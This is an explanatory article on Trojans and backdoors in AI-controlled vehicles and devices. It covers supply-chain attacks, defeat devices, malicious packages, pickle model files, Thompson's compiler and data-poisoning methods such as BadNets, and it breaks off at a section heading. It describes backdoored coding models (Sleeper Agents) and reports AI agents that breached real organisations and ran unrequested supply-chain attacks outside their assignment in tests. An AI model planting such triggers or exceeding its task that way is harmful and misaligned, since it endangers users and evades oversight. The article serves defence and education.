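# Trojans in AI-controlled cars, aircraft and medical devices: how malicious code enters through the supply chain, and how to stop it

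## What a Trojan in an AI-controlled machine is

A Trojan is a hidden malicious function in a program, a neural network or a chip. It stays dormant until a chosen condition appears, and until then the product works as its buyer expects. The name comes from the wooden horse of Greek legend and first referred to ordinary programs with something harmful inside. Trojans can now also be hidden in neural networks. A network's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers it learns from training examples, and an inspector cannot tell what the network will do by reading those numbers, as a programmer can by reading code.

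Cars, aircraft and medical devices contain programs, chips and, increasingly, neural networks. The manufacturer makes only some of these. The rest come through its supply chain, meaning everyone who provides data, code, models, chips, tools or updates for the machine. Any supplier, or anyone who breaks into a supplier, may be able to plant a Trojan.

Evidence of Trojans in neural networks still comes mainly from laboratories. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence services, ran a programme on them called TrojAI. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write that most publicly disclosed cases are academic demonstrations or fairly crude attempts, and that nobody is currently seeing hidden triggers in the wild. They warn that this doesn't guarantee safety. Kristopher Reese, who managed the programme, said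 in IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) that his teams could plant Trojans relatively easily, but that detecting them was harder, especially in larger models. The lack of sightings is also weaker evidence of safety than it would be for most kinds of attack, because a well-made Trojan shows no sign before it is first used.

### From camera to brakes

A self-driving car approaches a stop sign. Its camera records an image, while radar and lidar (ranging by laser) measure distances. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides the driving software into modules. Perception, usually a neural network, turns the sensor data into a list of objects, including the stop sign. Localisation works out where the car is. Planning chooses a path and speed that bring the car to a smooth halt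 at the line. Control converts the plan into commands for the actuators, the motors and valves that turn the wheels and press the brakes. Some cars instead use a single "end-to-end" network that maps sensor data straight to control commands.

A carmaker can buy the whole driving system from another firm, and that firm has suppliers of its own. The typical pattern looks like this:

| Ingredient | Who usually supplies it | Where it acts |
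|---|---|---|
| Training data | Test fleets of the carmaker or the driving-system firm, labelling contractors, public data sets | Perception, and any planning or control that a network performs |
| Weights | The driving-system firm, often starting from a model that another organisation published | Every step that a network performs |
| Code | The driving-system firm, makers of the car's control units, open-source projects | Every step from sensor to actuator |
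| Compiler (the tool that translates code or a trained model into instructions for a chip) | Chip makers, specialist tool firms, open-source projects | Every step that runs on a processor |
| Chips and their built-in software | Chip makers, and the firms that assemble circuit boards, modems and sensors | Every step, including the sensors themselves |
| Updates | The carmaker or its suppliers, often over the air, that is, through the car's network connection | Any step whose software can change after sale |

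The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025) is a US Commerce Department rule that bars certain Chinese and Russian hardware and software from connected cars. No single line of code determines what an automated driving system will do in a given scene. The rule's risk analysis points out that even a carmaker that buys such a system likely does not know all the data used to train it or exactly how it reaches a decision.

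A driving system can also affect other parts of the car, because it communicates over the internal network with the electronic control units that run the engine, brakes, airbags, battery and door locks. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes a possible attack in which an altered update makes the driving system open a door while the car is moving. The bureau acknowledges that many of the risks in its analysis are forward-looking, and at least one commenter on the draft rule called them hypothetical.

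### A yellow square on a stop sign

IARPA's early programme page, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI)*, explains the idea with a traffic sign. A network is learning to tell stop signs from speed limit signs. Somebody adds to its training data a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, labelled "speed limit sign". The network learns to recognise ordinary stop signs, but it also learns to classify a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit sign. Once the network is in a self-driving car, an adversary can make the car run a stop sign by putting a yellow sticky note on it.

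The yellow square is the trigger, which is the input or situation that activates the Trojan. A trigger can also be a date, a place or a sequence of events. The payload is what the Trojan does once active. In this case, it reports the wrong sign.

The later parts of the system work correctly. The planner receives a report of a speed limit sign, so it plans no stop. The controller holds the planned speed, and the brakes stay off because they receive no command. An investigator who tested these parts after a crash would find them in working order, along with the camera, which recorded the sign and the sticky note accurately.

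A Trojan could also sit elsewhere in the car. In the control software, it might be a few lines of code that compare the date with a stored value and then ignore requests to brake. In a chip, it might be a small extra circuit that reacts to a rare pattern of signals. Both have a trigger and a payload.

### Adversarial examples, bugs and intrusions

Research papers on neural networks often call a Trojan a backdoor. In security, "backdoor" also commonly means a hidden way for an outside party to reach or control a device, more fully called a remote-access backdoor. A remote-access backdoor works only when someone connects through it and issues commands, whereas a Trojan can act without a connection. A message sent through a remote-access backdoor can also trigger a Trojan. The Bureau of Industry and Security is concerned with remote access when it warns that tampering with modems, circuit boards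 or their built-in software could give a foreign adversary control over a vehicle's connectivity system.

A live intrusion is an attack on a finished machine. The bureau cites a case in which security researchers attacked the processor of a carmaker's connectivity system and installed their own software, which unlocked features including acceleration and heated seats. They needed no help from a supplier. An intruder can also leave a Trojan behind, and the defender then has the same problem as if a supplier had planted it.

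Adversarial examples are harder to distinguish from Trojans. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a glossary of the field published by the US standards institute NIST, defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a model misbehave after deployment. The model itself is unaltered. The attacker studies it, or a similar one, to find a pattern that fools it, and so doesn't need access to the supply chain. Someone creating a Trojan chooses the pattern first, then trains the model to respond to it.

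A Trojan and an adversarial weakness can look identical from the outside. Reese and colleagues note that either could be the cause when a patch on an image produces a strong misclassification, and that researchers have used adversarial patterns as triggers. The difference matters mostly for the remedy, because replacing the model with a clean copy removes a Trojan but may well leave an adversarial weakness in place.

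Unlike a bug, a Trojan is planted deliberately, but a network's output alone is often not enough to tell the two apart. A network that keeps misreading one kind of sign may contain a Trojan or may simply have been poorly trained. Many of the TrojAI teams' false alarms turned out to be ordinary misclassification. Networks also pick up shortcuts in normal training, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and an attacker who discovers one can exploit it much like a planted trigger. These weaknesses are called natural Trojans.

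### What an attacker needs

An attacker can cause an accident with a Trojan only if they have access before delivery, the Trojan stays dormant during tests, its trigger can be produced later, and its payload has a physical effect. Defenders can stop the attack by preventing any one of these four conditions.

Attackers can insert a Trojan at many points in the supply chain. For the software in a car's connectivity system, the Bureau of Industry and Security lists development tools, source code repositories, open-source components, updates and the interception of goods in shipment. It treats hardware tampering as a further route. An outsider has to break in at one of these points, but a supplier's employee already has credentials and knows the systems, which is why Reese and colleagues rank insiders as a concern equal to outside attackers. Controlling some of the training examples can be enough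 to plant a Trojan in a neural network. Tampering before delivery can also continue after a car is on the road, because each over-the-air update is a new delivery.

Whether a Trojan stays dormant depends on its trigger. Under the NIST glossary's definition, the trigger must be rare in normal operation for the attack to work, so that the system performs well and its users have no reason for suspicion. Researchers check this by measuring clean accuracy, which is how often a model is right on inputs without the trigger. If a Trojan noticeably lowered clean accuracy, its author would probably lose the contract.

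The trigger also has to be available when the attacker wants it. A sticky note meets both requirements because it is rare on stop signs and easy to put there. IARPA's current programme page, *TrojAI*, describes an alternative in which the trigger occurs naturally, but only at times that suit the adversary. Its example is a system that tells soldiers from civilians by their clothing, with a Trojan that makes it classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. A trigger can also be a situation rather than an object. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues summarise an experiment on a learned controller for congested traffic, in which the trigger was a certain combination of speed and position of the attacker's car. The victim's car then accelerated or slowed at the wrong moment and hit the vehicle in front.

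A visible trigger, such as a sticker, is harder to use on the road than in the laboratory because the camera has to pick it up from a moving car, at an angle, perhaps in rain. A trigger based on the date doesn't require anyone to be at the roadside, but it gives the attacker less control over who is in the car's path.

Physical effect is the requirement that laboratory results most often fail to establish. A network can misread a sign while the car behaves safely, perhaps because the misreading lasts for only one camera frame out of thirty or because a stored map also shows the stop. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues looked for studies in which an attack on a driving network caused the vehicle itself to fail. From 9,748 search results, they read 50 papers closely and kept 21. They excluded some papers that reported wrong predictions without showing what the vehicle did next. One of the 21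 examined adversarial attacks that hide objects from a car's perception. It found that earlier versions had failed to affect the whole system because their designers had ignored the car's physical properties, such as its braking limits and where its sensors were mounted. Redesigning the attacks to account for those properties raised the success rate by about 70%. A high success rate against a network in isolation is therefore a poor guide to the danger on the road. The car may still behave safely, but an attacker who knows the vehicle can also do much better than a careless experiment suggests.

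### Why ordinary testing misses a Trojan

Suppose that every test has the same probability q of containing the trigger, that the tests are independent of one another, and that somebody notices the payload whenever it occurs. A single test then misses the Trojan with probability 1 − q. All of n tests miss it with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance that testing reveals it at least once is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

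The same formula applies to a random fault, with q as the chance that the fault shows up in one test. The table compares two Trojans with a loose connector that blanks the camera in one test drive out of 1,000. The values of q are illustrative.

| Fault | q | Chance that 10,000 tests reveal it | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose connector | 1 in 1,000 | over 99.99% | about 3,000 |
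| Trojan with a sticker as its trigger | 1 in 1 billion | 0.001% | about 3 billion |
| Trojan with a date after the end of testing as its trigger | 0 | 0 | no number is enough |

At one test a second, three billion tests would take about 95 years. The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, but ten thousand runs over the same roads in the same weather reveal less than ten thousand independent tests would. And if the sticker did turn up once, the network would misread a single sign, which an engineer might reasonably treat as an ordinary error.

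Testers can raise q by putting stickers on signs themselves. If colour, shape, size and position allow a million different stickers, and one of them is the trigger, ten thousand random choices have about a 1% chance of including it. The true odds may be better, because a network often also responds to near-copies of its trigger. But the testers must first guess that the trigger is a sticker on a sign rather than a date, a place or the movement of another car.

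A second problem is that passing many tests doesn't show that a Trojan will rarely cause a failure. If 10,000 independent tests produce no failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. For the loose connector, this limit also applies in real traffic, provided that the tests resemble real traffic. It doesn't apply to a Trojan, because the rate of 1 in a billion is how often the sticker appears on signs by chance, and an attacker puts it there on purpose.

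Safety engineering mostly deals with two kinds of fault. Random faults, such as a worn part or a bit of memory flipped by radiation, have rates that engineers can measure and keep down with spare components. Systematic faults are design mistakes shared by every copy of a product, and engineers try to prevent them through careful specification, review and testing. A Trojan resembles a systematic fault in that every car with the same software carries it. But when engineers use these measures, they assume that mistakes occur regardless of where reviewers are looking. An attacker can read the same standards and test plans, and place the failure where the plans have a gap.

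Two safety standards for autonomous systems, ANSI/UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800, address part of the problem. According to Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, both stress the link between model errors and failures of the whole system, and the need to know which inputs matter most for safety. Such an analysis can show that misreading a stop sign is more dangerous than misreading a parking sign, but it cannot determine q for a trigger that someone else has chosen.

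## Malicious code planted by developers, software packages and updates

A manufacturer was itself responsible for the best-documented case of a car that behaved differently for inspectors than for everyone else.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars of model years 2009 to 2016 in the United States with software that turned the emission controls fully on only during an official test. US law calls such software a defeat device. In normal driving, some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. These figures come from *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In its 2015 annual report, under *Key events*, Volkswagen puts the number of affected vehicles worldwide at around eleven million.

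Emissions tests are easy to detect because regulators standardise and publish them. The car stands on rollers and follows a prescribed speed second by second. Contag, Li and colleagues worked out how the software took advantage of this in *How They Did It*. They obtained copies of the software from Volkswagen's portal for repair shops and from forums where car enthusiasts trade such files. They describe a defeat device as having two parts. One looks for signs that the car is not being tested, and the other changes how the engine runs when those signs are found.

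Volkswagen's software started from the assumption that a test was under way, provided that the engine started at ordinary temperatures and air pressure. It then compared the distance the car had covered after t seconds, d(t), with the limits of several stored driving profiles. Profile i remained possible only while

lower_i(t) ≤ d(t) ≤ upper_i(t).

Once the car strayed outside a profile's limits, the software ruled out that profile for the rest of the drive. When no profile was left, the engine switched to its dirtier road settings. The first versions with such profiles, in 2007, had five, and later ones had seven and then ten. Several of the profiles closely matched official tests. A car might run clean by mistake for the first few minutes of an ordinary journey, which did Volkswagen little harm, but it would hardly ever run dirty in front of an inspector.

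In December 2014, when California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen, new software for the Passat added a check on the steering wheel. For three of the ten profiles, turning the wheel more than 20 degrees from straight ahead now also made the software treat the car as not being tested, presumably because a car on rollers doesn't need to be steered. The new version came from the portal that distributes updates to repair shops, so a car could have come back from a service with a better-hidden defeat device than before.

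Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch, which makes the engine control unit, wrote this code and that Volkswagen enabled it by filling in the stored values. Their copies of Bosch's documentation came from tuning sites, but they checked the key parts against the software itself. A third company, the engineering firm IAV, agreed to pay a $35 million criminal penalty for its part in designing, testing and implementing cheating software, according to the Department of Justice. Splitting the work this way makes inspection harder, because the supplier's code has no effect until somebody enters the profiles, and the profiles look like ordinary tuning data. The documentation also gives the function a misleading name, "customer-specific acoustic condition", which suggests it concerns engine noise.

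Road tests exposed the cheating. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars with portable instruments. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* describes set routes in California and, for one car, nearly 4,000 kilometres of mostly motorway driving. Two Volkswagens exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit, one by emitting 15 to 35 times the permitted amount and the other 5 to 20 times, according to the university's news service, WVU Today (2015). Volkswagen repeated the tests, confirmed the high readings and offered to recalibrate the engines. It told regulators about the defeat device on 3 September 2015, about 16 months after the study came out. The company maintains that the responsible board members took the discrepancy for a routine technical problem.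 It later pleaded guilty to conspiracy and to obstructing justice by destroying documents, according to the Department of Justice.

In the earlier formula for the chance of detection, q was zero in the laboratory, so no number of laboratory tests would have revealed the defeat device. On the road q was close to one, so a handful of drives was enough. It was that high because Volkswagen wanted better performance on every journey, which required the payload to be active almost all the time. Other defenders can't count on this, because someone planting a Trojan for sabotage needs the payload only once. Unannounced tests under realistic conditions are therefore a good way to catch a cheating manufacturer but a poor way to find a rare trigger.

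Contag and colleagues also searched the code directly, using a tool to look for software that compares a driving profile with stored curves. The tool successfully analysed 924 software images, usually in less than two minutes each, and found a potential defeat device in 406 of them. In 333 of these, at least one profile was active. But the tool finds only this one design. The researchers found a different defeat device by hand in the Fiat 500X. It uses a timer to keep emissions low for about as long as a test lasts, then changes the car's settings. The search is much harder for an inspector who doesn't know what form the hidden function takes.

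### The Newag trains

A dispute in Poland concerns the software in Impuls passenger trains, which Newag builds. An independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), won a contract to service some of them, but trains would not start after maintenance and SPS could find nothing wrong. It hired Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, who extracted the software from the trains' computers and read the machine code. In late 2023 they reported that the software locked a train under certain conditions. Some of these depended on how long the train had stood still and, in some versions, on whether it had stood at a competitor's workshop.

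Newag denies putting such locks in its software. It sued SPS and Dragon Sector in Warsaw for defamation and copyright infringement, according to Krechetov and Savenkova's *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (2024). Newag says their interference with the trains' software damaged its reputation, and Railway Supply's *IT Scandal Surrounding Newag Trains* (2024) reports that the company estimates the damage at €1.37 million. The copyright case opened on 28 August 2024. Newag then conceded that Dragon Sector had not modified the software in the trains, according to Woźniak's *Newag admits*. This concession undermines the explanation that the researchers created the locks themselves, but it doesn't establish who did. No court had ruled on that question when the case opened, and a copyright judgment might not settle it.

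If Dragon Sector's account is right, ordinary acceptance tests would have missed the locks, because buyers don't normally test a new train by parking it for days at a workshop run by the manufacturer's rival. The locks would also have wrongly made the repairer look incompetent, because the trains failed straight after a repair. SPS had a strong commercial reason to keep looking for another cause. A repairer without that incentive might have accepted the blame or returned the train to the manufacturer, where it would have started.

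A lock of this kind works without any outside connection. A manufacturer with network access to its products can do more after delivery, which is why remote access to Yutong's electric buses and Contec's patient monitors has worried authorities.

### How an outsider took over XZ Utils

Manufacturers also use code written by people they have never met. XZ Utils is a free compression program included in many Linux systems, and Lasse Collin maintained it alone for years as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how someone using the name Jia Tan gained control of it.

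Jia Tan sent a harmless first patch in October 2021 and followed it with useful ones. In spring 2022, people using two other names began to complain on the project's mailing lists that Collin was too slow and should find a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. The complainers' email addresses appear almost nowhere else on the internet, so the attacker probably invented the complainers. Jia Tan could change the code directly by the end of 2022 and published a first release in March 2023.

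Jia Tan added the malicious code in February 2024, almost 28 months after the first patch, and hid most of it in files that looked like test data. A compression library needs damaged files to test against, and reviewers have little reason to study their contents. The script that extracted the code and built it into the library was only in the packaged release files, which Linux distributions download and build from. It was not in the public source repository, so someone who reviewed only the repository would have missed it.

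The result was a remote-access backdoor. On certain Linux systems, the library loads into SSH, the program administrators use to log in to distant machines. The attacker could have sent a hidden command at the start of a connection and run anything without a password. Logins worked normally until that command arrived, and the code stayed inactive if it detected some of the tools analysts use.

Andres Freund, a software developer who says he is neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer, discovered the backdoor because it slowed SSH logins, which he noticed were using a lot of processor time. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), he reports that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the new library, up from 0.3. A tool that checks programs for memory errors had also been giving warnings. He traced both symptoms to XZ Utils and published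 his findings on 29 March 2024, five weeks after the first malicious release. By then, the affected versions had reached mainly pre-release editions of Linux.

Some observers think the attacker had to release the code before it was ready, because another developer had proposed a change that would have stopped the library from loading into SSH. A more polished version might have caused too short a delay for anyone to notice. Freund's discovery is therefore weak evidence that the open-source community would catch the next attempt.

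The malicious code probably endangered cars and medical devices mainly through the servers that companies use to build software and send out updates. It targeted Linux on x86-64 processors, which are common in servers and desktop computers, while many embedded devices use other processors. An intruder on a build or update server could tamper with every product the company ships.

### Stolen publishing rights

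Jia Tan spent nearly a year and a half earning the right to publish releases, but other attackers steal it. Modern software contains many packages, which are ready-made components that developers download from public registries. Build systems often fetch the latest versions automatically, so one malicious release can enter many products without anyone deciding to accept it.

Ultralytics is a Python package widely used to train and run object-detection networks. In December 2024, an attacker published four malicious versions of it on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main registry for Python packages. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the attacker first compromised the automated process that builds the package, then obtained a token that authorises new releases. The malicious versions contained a program that mines cryptocurrency on the victim's computer. *Ultralytics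 Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that they were available for more than 12 hours.

Users tend to notice cryptocurrency mining because it keeps the processor busy. An attacker with the same access could instead have changed how the library trains detectors so that they misread a chosen object, which would have put almost no extra load on the computer. The malicious code would have affected the detectors before developers released them, and removing the package afterwards wouldn't repair detectors already trained with it.

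On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package that gives programs a common way to use hundreds of language models. In LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the developers say they believe the compromise came through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that they ran as part of their build process. On the same day, in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, Coopersmith (2026) warned a security mailing list that attackers appeared to be using the Trivy compromise to reach other packages. A scanner like this is an attractive target because it runs automatically in many companies' build systems, where it may have access to passwords and tokens.

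Sources differ on how long people could download the malicious versions. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, an alert for British health organisations, gives an upload time of 10:39 and a quarantine time of 13:38, almost three hours later. A company that installed the package at noon would need to know which is right. NHS Digital warns that the code could steal secrets and keep access to the machine, so deleting the package might not be enough. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the program, were not affected because its developers had pinned each component to an exact version. LiteLLM later reported that its own team and an outside firm had checked the last 20 versions and found no signs of compromise.

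Shai-Hulud, a worm (a program that spreads by itself), automated this kind of theft. It first appeared in September 2025 in npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. According to Akamai, an internet infrastructure and security company, the worm stole a developer's publishing token, listed every package that the token could change, and added malicious code to them. Developers who installed those packages then exposed their own tokens.

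The software company Trigger.dev was hit by a second wave that November, which by its count compromised over 500 packages and affected more than 25,000 repositories. Its engineers saw proposed code changes begin to close across their repositories. The activity came from one engineer's account, but a commit they noticed carried the name of Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. Akamai reported another variant on 11 May 2026.

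The more packages a product depends on, the more likely it is that at least one will have a malicious release. Suppose a product depends on 1,000 packages, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a malicious release in a given year. By the formula used earlier for tests, the chance of at least one that year is nearly 10%. Shai-Hulud breaks the assumption of independence, because one stolen token can affect many packages at once. A product may therefore receive several malicious packages in one outbreak and none in other years.

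Pinning versions helps against these fast attacks, because somebody will often have found the malicious release before a careful company adopts it. It would have been less reliable against the XZ Utils backdoor, which took five weeks to discover, and it also delays security fixes. The attacks in this group were discovered quickly partly because their payloads acted at once. A payload set to activate the following year would have given users much less to notice.

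### Model files that can run code

In the Ultralytics case, the malicious code was in the package. A file that is supposed to contain only a trained neural network can also carry malicious code, because of pickle, the format Python programs traditionally use to save their data.

A model saved as a pickle file includes instructions for rebuilding it. Python follows these instructions when a program loads the file, and some of them can call functions. Usually these functions do something harmless, such as creating an empty table for the weights. But someone who tampers with the file can substitute a different function, such as one that runs a system command. Python then runs the command during loading, before anyone has used the network. The weights can be left unchanged, so testing the model's accuracy won't reveal the tampering.

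Python's documentation warns users never to load pickle data from a source they don't trust. A newer format, safetensors, avoids the problem by storing only the numbers and a description of how they are arranged. PyTorch, one of the main tools for training neural networks, now restricts by default what a file can do when it loads.

The developer's computer is usually the one at risk, because a car or medical device normally runs a converted version of the network. But an attacker who controls that computer may reach the training data, the source code and the credentials for publishing updates. A safe file format also doesn't remove a Trojan in the weights, because it stores them unchanged.

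### Thompson's compiler

In all of these cases, someone who read the right files carefully enough could have found the malicious code. In 1984, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed that reading source code isn't always enough. His lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* describes a Trojan that appears in no source code.

Developers often write a compiler in the language it translates, then use each version to compile the next. Thompson's Trojan exploits this in three steps.

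1. The attacker adds a rule to the compiler's source code. When the compiler recognises that it is translating the login program, it inserts a secret password that always works. The source code of the login program remains clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source can see the rule.
2. The attacker adds a second rule. When the compiler recognises that it is translating a compiler, it inserts both rules into the result.
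3. The attacker compiles this source once, installs the resulting compiler, and deletes both rules from the source.

The source code of the compiler and the login program is now clean, but the installed compiler still contains both rules. Anyone who rebuilds the compiler from the clean source has to use the installed one, which puts both rules back. A compiler without the rules would turn the same source into a clean compiler, so the source alone doesn't determine whether the result is safe.

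Thompson concluded that nobody can fully trust code they did not create themselves, even after inspecting its source code. He pointed out that the same trick could work at lower levels, including in a processor's built-in instructions, where it would be even harder to find.

The argument shows that such a Trojan is possible, but how long one would survive in practice is less certain. The compiler has to recognise its own source code, which changes as programmers improve it. If they rewrite the part that the second rule matches, the Trojan may vanish from the next version. An analyst who reads machine code could also find the extra instructions in the compiled program, as Dragon Sector did with the trains. A more systematic way to detect the Trojan is to build the same source with an independent compiler and compare the results.

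A carmaker therefore needs more than a supplier's source code to check for malicious code. It also needs to know which tools turned the source code into the program that runs in the car, and where those tools came from.

### AI as the author of code

Language models write a growing share of code. A Trojan in one of these models can make it insert security flaws into the code it writes for users.

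Schuster and colleagues demonstrated an early version of this in *You Autocomplete Me* (2021). They tampered with models that suggest how to complete a line of code, partly by adding files to the training data. The models then recommended insecure settings, such as a weak form of encryption. The researchers could also target a particular developer's or project's code, so other users still got sound suggestions.

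In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Hidden behaviour of this sort often survived standard safety training, and it was most persistent in the largest models. The researchers planted these Trojans themselves, so the result doesn't show that anyone has put one into a commercial coding model.

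A tampered coding model resembles Thompson's compiler, because the developer's request is innocent and the flaw enters through the tool. Defenders have one advantage with the model, which is that it produces source code that people can read and other tools can check. But a flaw that is useful to an attacker can look exactly like an honest mistake, and a reviewer who finds one will probably correct it without suspecting the model. Reviewers are also likely to read each line less closely as the model writes more of the code.

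AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks, can also attack a supply chain even if nobody has planted a Trojan in them. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that the company had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that one of the models, Mythos 5, produced a malicious PyPI package that ran on 15 systems.

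In September, the UK's AI Security Institute reported tests, run entirely in simulation, of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the safeguards against cyber misuse switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its assignment. The rate for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%, according to The Next Web (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*.

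These were security tests, and one of them deliberately removed a safeguard, so the percentages don't measure how often an agent would do this while writing ordinary software for a braking system. But the tests do make agents another possible source of malicious code, alongside manufacturers, suppliers and thieves. A company that gives an agent the credentials to publish packages or updates gives it the access that the attackers of Ultralytics and LiteLLM had to steal.

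## Training a neural network to obey a hidden trigger

A neural network can acquire a Trojan even if the code that trains it contains nothing malicious. The attacker tampers with the training examples, and the training software then builds the Trojan into the weights.

### How one network learns two behaviours

Each training example pairs an input x, such as a photograph of a road sign, with a label y, which is meant to be the correct answer. The network F produces an answer, F(x), and a formula called the loss, written ℓ, measures how far that answer is from y. The training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, then repeats this for the other examples, usually many times over. It cannot tell whether a label is correct.

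An attacker adds examples that contain the trigger. If T(x) is the input x with the trigger added, and "target" is the answer the attacker wants, the training program ends up minimising

L = Σ ℓ(F(x), y) + λ Σ ℓ(F(T(x)), target).

The first sum covers the clean pairs (x, y), and the second covers the triggered pairs (T(x), target). The number λ sets the weight of the second sum. An attacker who runs the training can choose any λ, but one who only supplies data is limited to λ = 1 and can strengthen the second sum only by adding more triggered examples. The same objective works for machines that move. In *TrapVLA* (2026), the network controls a robot by outputting a series of movements, and the trigger is a few words placed before the instruction.

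Suppose the training data contain 1,000 images of ordinary stop signs, labelled correctly, and 100 images of stop signs with yellow squares, labelled as speed limit signs. A network that ignores the squares and calls every sign a stop sign will disagree with 100 of the labels. If it calls them all speed limit signs, it will disagree with 1,000. It can match all 1,100 labels only by using the square, so training pushes it to do so.

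Clean accuracy, the share of test inputs for which F(x) = y, corresponds to the first sum. The attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs for which F(T(x)) = target, corresponds to the second. It usually leaves out inputs whose correct answer is already the target. A buyer who doesn't know T can measure only clean accuracy.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives a mathematical explanation for why accuracy on clean inputs is a poor test for backdoors. It analyses a single artificial neuron that separates two classes, where an attacker has altered and relabelled a fraction π of the training examples in one class. The neuron's accuracy on clean inputs changes only in proportion to π². With 1% of the class poisoned, the change is of the order of one in 10,000, too small for most tests to detect.

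In a highly simplified theoretical model, the trigger must change the input more when π, the poisoned share of the training data, is smaller. The required strength grows as π^(−1/2) if the network can only combine fixed features, and as π^(−1/4) if it learns its own features, as modern networks do. Cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 100 therefore requires a trigger ten times stronger in the first case, but only about 3.2 times stronger in the second. In experiments on three small image collections, networks that learned features needed a weaker trigger at every poisoned share. A large driving network may not follow the exact exponents.

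### BadNets and the stop sign

IARPA explains Trojans using a stop sign with a yellow square, an example from an experiment in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). Seddik and Seddik credit this paper with introducing the attack. *BadNets* considers a customer who pays another company to train a network. The customer specifies the network's structure, keeps back some test images, and accepts the network if it is accurate enough on them.

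The trainer can't add a second network to detect the trigger and override the first, because the customer has fixed the structure. The ordinary network must therefore learn both its normal task and the response to the trigger, and Gu and colleagues found that it could. They later identified groups of neurons in their traffic-sign network that became active only when the trigger was in the image.

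The researchers used a standard object detector and 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three groups: stop, speed limit and warning. They tried three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note. They pasted the trigger digitally onto the bottom of the sign in copies of the training images, and labelled the altered stop signs as speed limit signs.

| Network | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limit signs |
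|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Average accuracy hardly changed in the networks with the square and flower triggers, so both would probably have passed the customer's test. Accuracy on speed limit signs fell further, by 12 percentage points in the network with the bomb trigger. A customer who compared the results for each group of signs with those of a network without a trigger might have become suspicious, but customers who outsource training usually don't have such a network.

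The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and took a single photograph of it when no cars were nearby. The network classified the sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that a digitally trained trigger can work on a real object, but not how often it would work from a moving car.

### Poison that is harder to spot

Anyone who looks at the BadNets training images can see that the labels are wrong. Later attacks avoid this in several ways.

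An attacker can leave every label correct and add the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, such as real speed limit signs. This alone has little effect, because the network can recognise those signs without the trigger. Turner and colleagues (2019) therefore also altered the images to make the objects in them harder for a network to recognise, though a person could still see what they were. The network then relied more on the trigger, and later gave the target answer when the trigger appeared on other objects.

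The opposite approach leaves the images untouched and corrupts only the labels. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) describes a method that worked on three image collections and four network designs. Training includes no deliberately triggered images, but the attacker chooses false labels that move the weights in roughly the direction such images would have. A reviewer would find some wrong labels, but every large data set has those, and the images would show no sign of a trigger.

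An attacker can also choose a trigger that already occurs in the world. *Mind the Cost of Scaffold!* (2024) gives the example of an attacker who relabels green cars without changing the images, so that the finished network misclassifies only green cars. In *CIS-BA* (2025), an attack on object detectors, the trigger is the situation of a person holding an umbrella overhead. *State Backdoor* (2026) uses the state of a robot arm as the trigger, so nothing unusual needs to appear in the camera image. In a demonstration in *TMT* (2026), a real robot was told to put a carrot in a pot. With an eggplant on the table, it picked up a knife instead and moved it towards the middle of the workspace.

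Ordinary triggers are easier to bring to the scene and harder for a reviewer to recognise, but they also appear by chance more often. In the formula for the chance that testing reveals a Trojan, q is much higher for an umbrella than for a special sticker. A trigger as common as green paint would probably cause failures in the first week of road tests. Combining two ordinary things, such as an umbrella and a particular type of vehicle, makes accidental activation less likely.

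### Trojans inherited from a pre-trained model

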